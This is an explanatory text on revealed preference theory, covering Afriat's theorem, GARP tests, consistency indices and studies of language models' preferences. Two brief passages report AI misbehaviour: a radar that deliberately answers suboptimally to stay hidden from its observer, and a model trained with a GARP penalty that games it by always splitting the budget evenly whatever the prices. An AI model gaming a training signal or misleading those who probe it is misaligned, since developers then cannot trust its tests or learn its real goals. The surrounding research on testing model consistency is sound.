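We can find numbers for the whole record by starting with a single week and adding the others in a suitable order. Exact ties in cost need more care, because a larger λ has no effect when the extra cost is zero. Dziewulski and colleagues give a recursive formula that covers these ties.

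The inequalities then yield an explicit utility function:

U(x) = minₜ { uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) }

Each term is linear and rises with the quantity of every good, so the minimum, U, is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) = uₜ. For any basket the shopper could have afforded in week t, the extra cost is zero or negative, so the term for that week is at most uₜ. U is therefore at most uₜ for every affordable basket, which makes the basket the shopper bought a best choice.

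### A violation and a rationalization

For the shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2), the other basket cost 2 less than the chosen one in both weeks, so Afriat's inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive.

Now suppose the shopper buys (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 6) at prices (2, 1), again spending $10 each week. The other basket would have cost $14 both times, so neither purchase implies anything about the other and GARP holds. The inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂. One solution sets both u's to 10 and both λs to 1. Writing a for apples and b for bananas, Afriat's formula gives

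U(a, b) = min { a + 2b, 2a + b }

Both baskets have a utility of 10. In the first week a + 2b could not exceed 10, so no affordable basket had a higher utility than (6, 2). In the second week 2a + b could not exceed 10, so none had a higher utility than (2, 6). Other solutions to the inequalities give other utility functions, some of which rank one basket above the other.

For longer records, a computer can check GARP by treating each week as a point and drawing an arrow from week t to week s if basket xₛ cost no more than xₜ in week t. Warshall's algorithm then finds every pair of weeks connected by a chain of arrows, in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of weeks. The record violates GARP if a chain leads from t to s and xₜ was strictly cheaper than xₛ in week s.

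The other way is to use a linear programming solver to check whether Afriat's inequalities have a solution. For 1,000 purchases, there are about a million inequalities in 2,000 unknowns. Solvers cannot directly handle a strict condition such as λₜ > 0, so Krishnamurthy replaces it with λₜ ≥ 1. This doesn't affect whether a solution exists, because multiplying any solution by a positive constant gives another solution. The arrows show which purchases conflict, and if none do, the solver also gives the numbers for a utility function.

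### What finite data on linear budgets cannot reject

A budget is linear if each good has a fixed price per unit. Afriat's theorem implies that if a finite record of choices from such budgets fits a locally non-satiated preference, it also fits a utility function that is continuous, concave and monotonic. The record therefore can't refute any of these three properties without also refuting utility maximization. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) call this one of the theorem's most surprising implications.

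A shopper whose true utility is a² + b² dislikes mixtures, since ten apples have a utility of 100 and five of each fruit only 50. On a linear budget, this shopper buys only the cheaper fruit. Someone with the concave utility a + b does the same, and if the prices are equal, is indifferent among all the baskets that use up the budget. So a + b rationalizes every choice the first shopper could make on linear budgets, although it misdescribes how that shopper feels about mixtures.

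Monotonicity works similarly. A shopper who finds bananas disgusting never buys one, and neither does a shopper who values a banana at a thousandth of an apple, unless apples cost more than a thousand times as much as bananas. Because a finite record has finitely many prices, some small enough positive value for bananas will always fit it. The observer still needs the weak local form of the assumption about quantity, but the stronger form then rules out no additional data.

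Purchases that satisfy GARP can still rule out some kinds of utility function. If a shopper buys (5, 5) at prices (1, 2) and again at (2, 1), GARP holds, but any concave utility function that fits must have a kink at that basket, so the purchases rule out a smooth one. Philip Reny showed in 2015 that GARP guarantees an increasing utility function even for infinite records, but that some infinite records that satisfy it rule out a continuous increasing function and some a concave one.

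### Nonlinear budgets and other menus

Real budgets often have bulk discounts, surcharges or package deals. Forges and Minelli extend Afriat's theorem to such budgets by describing the affordable baskets in week t with an increasing function gₜ, which is zero at the basket the shopper bought and positive at unaffordable ones. GARP has the same form as before, and gₜ(xₛ) replaces the extra cost pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) in the inequalities. The resulting utility function is still continuous and increasing, but it may not be concave.

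Data can now refute concavity. Suppose the stand offers either ten apples or a bag of six apples and six bananas, and the shopper takes the apples. The next day the stand offers ten bananas or the same bag, and the shopper takes the bananas. With a concave utility function, a mixture of two baskets is at least as good as the worse of them. Five of each fruit is halfway between the two baskets the shopper took, so it would be at least as good as the bag. But the bag contains more of both fruits, so no concave, increasing utility function fits both choices, while a² + b² does.

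Forges and Minelli give a test for smooth budgets whose affordable baskets form a convex set, so that any mixture of affordable baskets is also affordable. The observer replaces each budget with the linear one that touches it at the chosen basket, then checks GARP. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) find the exact condition for more general budgets, using the weaker requirement that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. They also show that if the *unaffordable* baskets form a convex set, any data that satisfy GARP are consistent with this requirement, so it cannot be tested separately. Bulk discounts that make each further unit of a good cheaper can produce such budgets.

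Many choices don't involve quantities of goods. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) replaces "more is better" with any ranking that the observer is willing to assume all agents share. The ranking may leave most pairs of options unranked. In the paper's version of GARP, a chosen option is revealed preferred to everything on the menu and to anything the ranking places below an option on the menu. Choices satisfy this version of GARP if and only if some preference that respects the ranking rationalizes them.

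The choice of ranking can matter more than the amount of data. Suppose someone has $2 to spend on claims on a fair coin toss. A claim that pays $1 on heads costs $2, while one that pays $1 on tails costs $1. The person buys one heads claim. A single purchase can't violate ordinary GARP, and a utility function that gives much more weight to money received on heads fits it. But the same $2 would have bought two tails claims, with an equal chance of winning twice as much. If the observer ranks one lottery above another whenever it offers better chances of larger prizes (first-order stochastic dominance), this one choice refutes the hypothesis that the person maximizes a utility function consistent with that ranking.

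Marcel Richter's 1966 theorem covers arbitrary menus without any such ranking. It requires the observer to know every option the agent would have accepted from each menu, so the options left out must be strictly worse than the accepted ones. If the agent takes only one option at a time, a single choice doesn't show which others it would also have accepted.

### Measuring near-consistency

GARP either holds or fails, and Dziewulski and colleagues report that real purchase records commonly violate it. Economists have therefore developed measures of how serious a violation is.

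The most common measure, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), weakens the comparisons between baskets. For a number e between 0 and 1, a basket counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other cost at most e times as much at the prices when the first was bought. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e for which no forbidden cycle remains. For the shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2), the other basket cost $8 against $10 both times. The contradiction remains for any e above 0.8, but at 0.8 the strict comparisons disappear, so the CCEI is 0.8. If two baskets form a cycle with different cost ratios, the CCEI is the larger ratio, since removing one comparison breaks the cycle.

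*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends interpreting the CCEI as a measure of wasted money. On this reading, a CCEI of 0.8 means that some utility function fits the shopper's record if we allow that they could have reached the same utility for as little as 80 percent of the money they spent.

The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much money a trader could extract from an inconsistent shopper. The trader buys each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sells it to the shopper in the week when the shopper pays $10 for it. Ignoring storage of the fruit, the trader makes $4 from the shopper's total spending of $20, so the index is 0.2. A record with many cycles has an index value for each, and researchers must combine them. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*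 (2025) averages the values for cycles of two purchases.

The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the observations that a single utility function can rationalize. It doesn't need prices, so it also works for the original fruit stand. If we rule out ties, dropping Thursday's orange leaves three consistent days out of four, so the index is 0.75. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses this index because the CCEI is awkward for agents with an ideal amount of something. The CCEI shrinks budgets toward a fixed point and assumes that more is better.

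These measures can disagree about which record is worse:

| Record | CCEI | Money pump index | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2), then (2, 6) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 4), then (4, 2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| (2, 4), then (6, 2) | 1 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| Apple, banana, orange | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |

All the two-week records use prices (1, 2) and then (2, 1). The three-fruit cycle is the worst record by the first two measures, but the best of the three inconsistent records by the Houtman-Maks index, because dropping one purchase in three makes it consistent.

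*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out a defect in the CCEI that the third record shows. In the first week the shopper paid $10 for (2, 4) when (6, 2) also cost $10. In the second week the shopper paid $14 for (6, 2) when (2, 4) cost $8. These purchases violate GARP, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is a perfect 1. The money pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, though it can jump after a tiny change in what the shopper buys.

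Andrews wants a measure that developers could use to evaluate or train language models. A developer would ask a model to divide a budget among goods at various prices, then penalize it by 1 minus the CCEI of its answers. A smooth measure is preferable for this purpose, and drawing the prices at random makes exact ties so unlikely that the defect almost never matters. The penalty favors consistency without specifying which utility function the model should have.

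A CCEI near 1 also supports only the hypothesis that a subject maximizes some utility function. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, reanalyzed three experiments on choice under risk, each with over 1,000 subjects. Many subjects were consistent with maximizing some utility function but far from maximizing expected utility. The CCEI cannot detect this difference because it shrinks budgets without changing relative prices, and expected utility restricts how choices respond to relative prices.

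### Testing before estimating

Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's theorem as a method of inverse reinforcement learning. His main example is an adversary's radar. He calls a radar "cognitive" if it maximizes a utility function under a constraint. The observer wants to know whether the radar is cognitive and, if so, what its utility function might be.

In one version the radar divides its time among several drones that the observer controls. The share of time it spends on each drone plays the part of a quantity bought. The "price" of a drone is the precision with which the radar can already predict its movements, which the observer can change by making the drone fly more or less erratically. The radar's budget is a limit on the average precision it can achieve across all the drones. The procedure has four steps:

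1. The observer flies the drones in several patterns and records how the radar divides its time in each.
2. A GARP check determines whether any increasing utility function fits the record.
3. If one does, the observer solves Afriat's inequalities and obtains a set of utility functions.
4. To predict the response to a new flight pattern, the observer finds every division of time that would still satisfy GARP when added to the record.

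The last step also works for the fruit example. Suppose the shopper who bought (6, 2) and then (2, 6) now has $8 to spend, and each fruit costs $1. GARP allows anything from two to six apples, with the rest of the money spent on bananas. Buying seven apples and one banana would violate GARP, because that basket would have cost $9 in the first week, when the shopper spent $10 on (6, 2), and (6, 2) is affordable again now. A purchase outside the predicted range would therefore refute utility maximization.

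Standard inverse reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the GARP check because it assumes that the observed policy is optimal. Its inequalities always have a solution, since a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them, as in the gardener's case. Afriat's inequalities sometimes have no solution because every λₜ must be positive, meaning that more money always has some value to the agent. If rewards may depend on actions, forbidding constant rewards would not let the standard method reject optimality as Afriat's can, because other trivial rewards would remain.

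Krishnamurthy describes revealed preference as a generalization of the classical method because it tests for maximization, lets the observer probe the agent and allows continuous responses. But it is narrower in one respect, because Afriat's theorem treats each response as a choice from that period's budget alone, whereas the gardener's decision to wait makes sense only because of next week's fruit. The radar test also depends on the observer specifying the budget correctly and on the radar keeping the same utility function.

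A system can fail the test for reasons other than not maximizing utility. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) note that errors in measuring a radar's responses can produce violations even if the radar is maximizing utility, and they develop a statistical test that allows for such errors. They also mention that a radar aware of the probing might deliberately respond suboptimally to confuse the observer. It could then fail the test because its actual objective included staying hidden, which the observer's model left out.

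## How much does passing a consistency test show?

Passing GARP is evidence about an agent only if the agent could have failed. A shopper observed once always passes, even one choosing at random, because a violation requires at least two purchases. The empirical content of utility maximization, meaning how much behavior it rules out, therefore depends on the prices and budgets in the data.

### Random choice as a benchmark

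In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure the power of a GARP test, which is its chance of detecting someone who isn't maximizing anything. He calculated how often hypothetical shoppers who spend their whole budget at random would violate GARP.

Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend in each of two weeks. Apples cost $1 and bananas $2 in the first week, and the prices are reversed in the second. The purchases violate GARP only if each week's basket would also have been affordable in the other week. A shopper who buys x apples in the first week spends the rest on (10 − x)/2 bananas, and this basket would cost 2x + (10 − x)/2 = 5 + 1.5x dollars in the second week. It is affordable then if x is at most 3⅓, which is true of a third of the possible choices. The same calculation for the second week's basket also gives a third. A shopper who chooses at random each week therefore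 fails with probability 1/9 and passes about 89 percent of the time.

Reinhard Selten gave this idea a general form in 1991. The *area* of a theory is the share of all feasible outcomes that the theory allows. For GARP, it is the share of all possible ways of spending the budgets that contain no forbidden cycle, which is 0.89 here. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford later scored the theory against real data by subtracting its area from the share of people who pass. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means people pass exactly as often as random shoppers would.

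More weeks can make the test much harder to pass. If the two price lists alternate for 24 weeks, a shopper fails the test if they buy at most 3⅓ apples in at least one week when apples are cheap and at most 3⅓ bananas in at least one week when bananas are cheap. Random shoppers pass only about 1.5 percent of the time.

| Test | Share who pass (invented) | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
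| 24 weeks | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.585 |

The longer test supports the theory far better, although many more people fail it. The area also determines how much an observer can learn from a single agent. If the observer is undecided between the agent maximizing a utility function and the agent choosing at random, a pass multiplies the odds of maximization by 1 divided by the area, which is 1.125 for the two-week test and about 65 for the 24-week test.

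However, random choice is an easy alternative to rule out. A shopper who always spends half the money on each fruit passes GARP at any prices, because someone maximizing the product of the two quantities would do the same. The shopper may have no such goal and split the money out of habit. The test has no power to detect a habit like this, even when it has high power to detect random choice.

### Why more goods make GARP easier to satisfy

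Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that GARP violations eventually become rarer as goods are added, even though choosing among many goods seems harder than choosing between two. With the number of purchases fixed, the area of GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets, the area is 0.82 with two goods and 0.95 with three.

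A larger fruit stand shows the reason. Suppose half the fruits cost $1 in the first week and $2 in the second, the other half do the reverse, and the shopper has $10 each week. A basket that divides the money evenly among all the fruits would cost $12.50 in the other week, because $5 of the spending would become $10 and the other $5 would become $2.50. A basket is affordable in both weeks only if the shopper spends at most a third of the money on the fruits that are cheap in the week of purchase. With two fruits, a third of all possible divisions meet this condition. With twenty, few do, because low spending on some of the ten cheap fruits is usually offset by higher spending on others.

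| Fruits | Chance that one week's basket is affordable in the other | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.979 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.996 |

When there are many goods, most of the possible ways to divide a budget spread the money thinly across them. Crawford and Tian compare this to tossing coins. If you toss many coins, you will usually get close to half heads, because there are far more ways to get that than to get nearly all heads.

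Their general proof treats each possible record of purchases as a point in a space of budget shares. Every possible cycle of revealed preference occupies a region of that space, and the proof shows that all these regions shrink:

1. Divide each week's prices by that week's budget, and compare the prices of successive weeks around a cycle. For every good, the ratios multiply to 1, because the cycle ends in the week where it began.
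2. At each step, take the plain average of the ratios over all goods. An arithmetic average is at least as large as a geometric one, so these averages multiply to at least 1 around the cycle. If the ratios differ between goods, the product exceeds 1, and at least one step has an average ratio above 1.
3. At that step an evenly spread basket would be too expensive. The cycle can occur only if the shopper concentrated spending on goods with low ratios.
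4. The share of budget divisions that lean this far shrinks exponentially with the number of goods.
5. A fixed number of purchases allows only a fixed number of cycles, so their combined share shrinks exponentially too.

The proof shows that the area is at least 1 − C·exp(−cK), where K is the number of goods, C is the number of possible cycles (about a million for ten purchases), and c is a positive constant that depends on the prices. It assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that prices keep varying across goods as more are added. The bound doesn't imply that every additional good raises the area. A second proof, from Afriat's inequalities, lowers C to 90 for ten purchases.

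Crawford and Tian simulated prices to see whether this matters for realistic numbers of goods. The simulated prices vary as much as those in a record of nearly a million grocery transactions by 2,100 households around Denver. With 10 observations, the area exceeds 0.9 once there are 9 goods and 0.95 once there are 11. Doubling the observations to 20 raises these numbers only to 13 and 15, and even with 50 observations the area reaches 0.95 by the time there are 20 goods. Reducing price variation helps more, because the budgets then cross more often. With 25 observations, halving the spread parameter of the price distribution raises the number of goods at which the area reaches 0.9 from 14 to 42.

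These figures count every division of the budget equally, and with many goods most divisions are nearly even. Real households spend most of their money on a small share of the goods a supermarket sells. A careless household could therefore violate GARP more often than the area suggests, so an area of 0.99 does not mean that 99 percent of careless households would pass.

#### Separable preferences and better experiments

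Economists can recover some empirical content by assuming more about preferences. Under weak separability, goods fall into groups, and the ranking of combinations within a group does not depend on anything outside it. How a shopper ranks baskets of fruit, for example, would not depend on how much bread is at home. Additive separability goes further and makes total utility a sum of one utility for each group. Crawford and Tian computed the area for 24 goods and 10 observations:

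| Assumption | 3 groups of 8 goods | 6 groups of 4 goods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| Weak separability | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Additive separability | 0.66 | 0.005 |

No fast method is known for checking the full weak separability condition, so the simulation checks only some of its consequences, and the true areas may be lower. Adding the assumption means that random shoppers almost never pass a test that almost nobody could fail without it. But a person who fails the stricter test may still be maximizing a utility function, one in which bread affects the ranking of fruit.

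Experimenters can also choose the budgets. A widely used design by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues fixes them in advance, drawing them from a range where they cross often. With 25 budgets and 20 goods, this design's area is 0.60, compared with 0.99 for the grocery prices. Another approach adapts each budget to the previous choice, so that the last basket is exactly affordable at the new prices. With 20 budgets and 10 goods, its area is 0.97, worse than the 0.77 for unadapted grocery prices. When one price is extreme, the adjustment moves the new budget so far that it hardly crosses the others.

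### Close fits and unlucky questions

Area counts a near miss as a complete failure, which can be misleading for theories with exact formulas. Suppose a formula with three adjustable numbers predicts how much money someone would accept instead of each of 25 gambles. Its area is zero because it can exactly match only a vanishing share of the possible sets of answers, yet it may come close to most of them.

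Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang measure a theory's *restrictiveness* by how poorly it fits randomly generated hypothetical data. They fit the theory to each data set as well as possible, average the remaining errors, and divide by the average error of a simple baseline theory. A result of 0 means that the theory can fit anything, and 1 means that it fits arbitrary data no better than the baseline. A useful theory is restrictive and still fits real data well. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that some economic models with only a few parameters are very flexible, so counting parameters is a poor guide to how much a theory rules out.

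Pathikrit Basu and Federico Echenique studied a different problem, which is that a researcher who wants a theory to succeed might choose questions that could never refute it. They measured this danger with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. For a theory of choice, it is the largest number of questions a researcher can choose so that every possible pattern of answers fits the theory. For strict rankings of three fruits, the VC dimension is 2, because any answers about two pairs fit some ranking, while answers about all three pairs might form a cycle. For n options it is n − 1, since any larger set of pairs contains a loop.

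For choice under uncertainty, Basu and Echenique found that the VC dimension of expected utility grows only in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. In the maxmin theory, an agent considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst one. This theory's VC dimension is infinite when there are three or more states, so a researcher could ask any number of questions without any possible answers refuting it. The number of random examples needed to predict new answers reliably also grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so a theory that is hard to refute gives little help in predicting what an agent will do next.

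A theory with infinite VC dimension can still be testable. If someone chooses between pairs of fruit baskets, and no basket appears twice or has more of both fruits than another, some increasing utility function fits any set of answers, however many pairs there are. The VC dimension of utility maximization over baskets is therefore infinite. Yet the purchases (2, 4) and (4, 2) were enough to refute utility maximization. In practice, how much passing a test shows depends on whether the questions asked could have produced a contradiction.

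### Language models on budget tasks

The first GARP tests of language models used small budget problems. Andrews recounts that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two-good budget problems covering risk, time, social preferences and food. The average efficiency index (CCEI) exceeded 0.997 in every domain, higher than the average for human subjects in comparable experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tests four models on the risk and social tasks. In the risk task, a model divides 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. Each account converts points to money at its own rate, which changes between rounds, and one account, picked at random, pays out.

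With two goods and 25 budgets that cross, random choices would rarely pass, as in the 24-week example. But a model that always put 50 points in each account would get a perfect score. Someone who maximized the expected logarithm of the payoff would divide the points the same way, so GARP cannot distinguish this attitude to risk from a habit of answering "50 and 50". An observer who sees a high score should therefore check whether the allocation changes with the exchange rates.

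People can fail this test, and they do much worse on it when they face three goods and more rounds. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports that only 20 of 154 subjects in an earlier portfolio experiment satisfied GARP over 50 budgets. The average CCEI across all the subjects was 0.870.

Andrews suggests that GARP would be a more demanding test of language models in settings richer than two goods and a few budgets, since researchers can question a model as often as they like. However, Crawford and Tian's theorem implies that adding budgets strengthens the test, while adding goods weakens it unless the researcher also adds budgets or assumes separability.

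### Language models on pairwise choices

In most of the recent tests, a model chooses between two described options. The random benchmark is useful here too, because a model without any preferences can easily score well on some measures of consistency.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. Each model answered "A" or "B" without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster read or estimated the probability of each label and computed six scores between 0 and 1. The last column below gives the approximate scores of a hypothetical model with no preferences, whose two label probabilities are equal except for tiny random differences.

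| Score | What it requires | Twelve models | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answering with an offered label | 0.76 to 1.00 | 1 |
| Reflexivity | Equal probabilities for identical portfolios | 0.00 to 0.84 | 1 |
| Monotonicity | Favoring higher return with lower risk | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Transitivity | No cycles among three portfolios | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 | 0.99 |
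| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Same odds between two portfolios when a worse third is added | 0.12 to 0.92 | 1 |

The continuity value is based on eight points along each path, the number used for the proprietary models. The imaginary model would fail only if all eight random differences had the same sign, which happens about once in 128 paths.

Only monotonicity and transitivity are therefore real evidence of preferences, and the twelve models do far better than chance on both. Reflexivity and independence measure whether irrelevant features disturb a model's choices, and a model can score well on them by responding weakly to everything. Llama 3.1 8B has the best scores on these two tests and the weakest response to return and risk. Gemma 4 has the strongest response, nearly forty times as large as Llama's, and the worst independence score.

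#### The dispute over emergent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating Earth. They asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a utility model that allows for noise. In the largest language models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples, and the utility model fit the choices of larger language models better. From these results they made a much broader claim, that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

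If the model answered each pair with a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, so 1 percent is far from random. But a chooser with only coarse preferences could also produce a rate this low. If it sorted the 500 outcomes into six equal grades, from terrible to wonderful, and tossed a coin between outcomes of the same grade, about 0.7 percent of triples would be cyclic, because a cycle can arise only when all three outcomes share a grade. The low rate of cycles is therefore good evidence that large models rank outcomes at least coarsely, but weaker evidence for fine comparisons, such as Mazeika and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

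They also checked whether the rankings predict other behavior. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that utility functions fitted to a fixed set of answers are easy to obtain, and that real values should carry over to new cases. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from the same list, making a seven-step ladder for each. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They compared 100 ladders with 30 fixed outcomes, asking each question 20 times, and counted how often the share of choices for the ladder outcome rose or stayed the same at every step up the ladder.

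| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more consistent, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle-sized one, which conflicts with the claim that coherence grows with scale.

This test is strict in that seven different shares in random order would rise throughout only once in 5,040 times, and one stray answer can spoil an otherwise rising sequence. It is also lenient, because a model that always chooses the ladder outcome, however bad the version, passes since its share never falls. The ladders also need to match the tested model's own ranking. If the model disagreed about which version was better, a falling share would reflect different values rather than a contradiction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and Ajayi and colleagues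 kept only those whose order GPT-5.5 confirmed. Because a tested model could still disagree with that order, they also ask each model to compare the steps of a ladder with each other.

The two findings are compatible. Triples drawn from 500 very different outcomes mostly involve easy comparisons, while neighboring steps on a ladder differ by only one property. A model with a coarse ranking would produce few cycles in the first test and many reversals in the second. Together, the studies suggest that large models have stable broad preferences, but much less stable preferences between close options.

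### Wording and the order of options

Researchers usually remove the effect of option order before they test for consistency. Mazeika and colleagues average a model's answers over both orders. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, this average is one half, and the model appears indifferent. Indifference doesn't violate transitivity, so an obvious inconsistency disappears from the results. Buchanan and Foster similarly compute transitivity from answers corrected for position. Their high scores apply to an average over two presentations, but a user normally asks only once.

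Position bias matters more when the options are closer in value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven open-weight models chose the same position after the options were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 percent where the fitted utilities were equal. When models explained their reasoning before answering, the estimated position bias grew in all four models tested, and in one it also changed direction.

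Wording can change a model's apparent goal while leaving the model consistent. Buchanan and Foster gave the same portfolios to the open-weight models in three phrasings. Llama 3.1 8B had a transitivity score above 0.97 in each, but its estimated risk aversion was about 60 times as high with the original wording as with a compact list of the same numbers. An observer who used only one phrasing would have found the model consistent and attributed to it a level of risk aversion that did not hold under another phrasing.

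Mazeika and colleagues found more stability. They translated their questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But the correlation can be high over hundreds of very different outcomes even if there are large changes among those with similar utilities, for the same reason that coarse grades produce few cycles.

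These changes affect the form of a question rather than the model's situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) treats the context in which developers deploy a model as reshaping its preferences. Andrews cites Wen's 2025 finding that telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduces its compliance with GARP.

Whether a change of answer counts as an inconsistency depends on what the researcher treats as the same choice. Andrews would test a model within one assigned role, because an economist and a biologist may reasonably choose differently, but would count contradictory answers to paraphrases of the same question as violations. That seems right if the aim is to learn what a model wants in a given role. Someone asking whether the model has one goal in every role needs to pool answers across roles, because passing within each role would not show that the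 goal is the same.

### Training a model to pass

As Andrews points out, once a model's choices satisfy GARP, no other test of the same choices can show that they fail to maximize a utility function. This remains true if developers trained the model with a penalty for GARP violations, but the training changes what passing shows. In a model trained without this penalty, consistency on a demanding test is surprising unless something stable organizes the choices. A model trained until it passes would pass with almost any goal, or with no goal beyond giving consistent answers to such questions, so its result is mainly evidence that the training worked.

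A model could also reduce the penalty in uninteresting ways. For example, it could bring the penalty to zero by ignoring prices and always spending half of the budget on each good. Andrews recommends the penalty only as a complement to other training signals.

Aguiar and Kashaev raise practical objections to such a penalty. It may disturb training in unexpected ways, developers must decide how heavily to weight it, and earlier research found that the CCEI depends strongly on how an experiment is designed. Instead, they made the training data consistent. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers by drawing purchases at random and keeping each purchase only if it did not create a GARP violation. Their model, Chronos-2, is an Amazon time-series forecasting model rather than a language model.

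By Afriat's theorem, each record that passes this filter has a utility function that rationalizes it, even though no preference produced any of the choices. Passing the test therefore cannot show that an agent consulted a utility function, even when the test is powerful enough to rule out unfiltered random choice.

Training on the artificial records still reduced Chronos-2's error in forecasting the choices of the 154 human subjects, by 31 percent one round ahead and by 17 to 18 percent over longer periods. Most of these subjects violated GARP themselves. The experiment compares the trained model with the original one and with random guesses, but not with a model trained on unfiltered purchases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how budgets and prices work rather than from GARP.

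Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward different goals, one almost neutral about risk and the other clearly averse to it. On portfolios that neither copy had seen in training, both scored perfectly on monotonicity and at least 0.95 on transitivity, and their choices closely matched the intended attitudes to risk. An observer could not have worked out which copy had which goal from the consistency scores alone.

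The training also directly penalized position bias, cycles and sensitivity to a worse third option, the same failures that the scores measure. The risk-averse copy's independence score rose to 0.80, from 0.59 in an earlier version trained without all of these penalties. Its estimated risk aversion stayed almost the same, at about 0.0045 on Buchanan and Foster's scale. Developers can therefore make a model look much more consistent while hardly changing the goal that best fits its choices.

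## How much of a utility function do consistent choices pin down?

Agents with different goals can all pass GARP, so passing it doesn't identify an agent's goal. For one-off choices, economists have worked out which features of a utility function the choices determine. These features depend on whether the options are sure outcomes or lotteries, and on whether the agent always chooses the same way from the same menu.

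### Sure outcomes fix a ranking

If u rationalizes someone's choices among sure outcomes, then so does f(u) for any strictly increasing function f, because u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)). Utility that represents only a ranking is called *ordinal*. At the fruit stand, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit the choices as well as 100, 7 and 0, even though the gaps between successive fruits are 1 and 1 in the first set and 93 and 7 in the second.

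A ranking of baskets still contains information about trade-offs. Suppose a shopper maximizes a·b, the number of apples times the number of bananas. At the basket (4, 2), utility rises at a rate of 2 per apple and 4 per banana, so for small changes the shopper would give up half a banana per apple. Squaring the utility function multiplies both rates by the same amount, so the trade-off stays the same. The functions √(ab) and a²b² both rank baskets as a·b does, but each further apple adds less utility than the one before under √(ab) and more under a²b². Choices among sure outcomes therefore cannot show whether marginal utility diminishes.

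### Varian's bounds

A finite record of choices determines only part of a shopper's ranking of baskets. In 1982 Hal Varian showed how to tell which unbought baskets must be better than a given basket, which must be worse, and which could be either.

Take the shopper who bought (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 6) at prices (2, 1), spending $10 each week. Assume that more fruit is better and that utility is concave, as in Afriat's construction. Here is how some other baskets compare with (3, 3), which the shopper never bought:

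| Basket | Compared with (3, 3) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) and (2, 6) | Better | The shopper bought each when (3, 3) cost only $9 |
| (4.5, 2.5) | Better | It is halfway between (3, 3) and the better basket (6, 2) |
| (2, 2) | Worse | It has less of both fruits |
| (4, 0) | Worse | (3, 3) is halfway between it and the better basket (2, 6) |
| (5, 1) | Open | Fitting functions disagree |

Since (3, 3) is the midpoint of (4, 0) and (2, 6), concavity makes its utility at least the average of theirs. The utility of (2, 6) is higher than that of (3, 3), so the utility of (4, 0) must be lower than that of (3, 3).

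Two functions that fit both purchases rank (3, 3) and (5, 1) in opposite orders. The function min{a + 2b, 2a + b} assigns 9 to (3, 3) and 7 to (5, 1), while min{a + 2b + 3, 2a + b} assigns 9 to (3, 3) and 10 to (5, 1).

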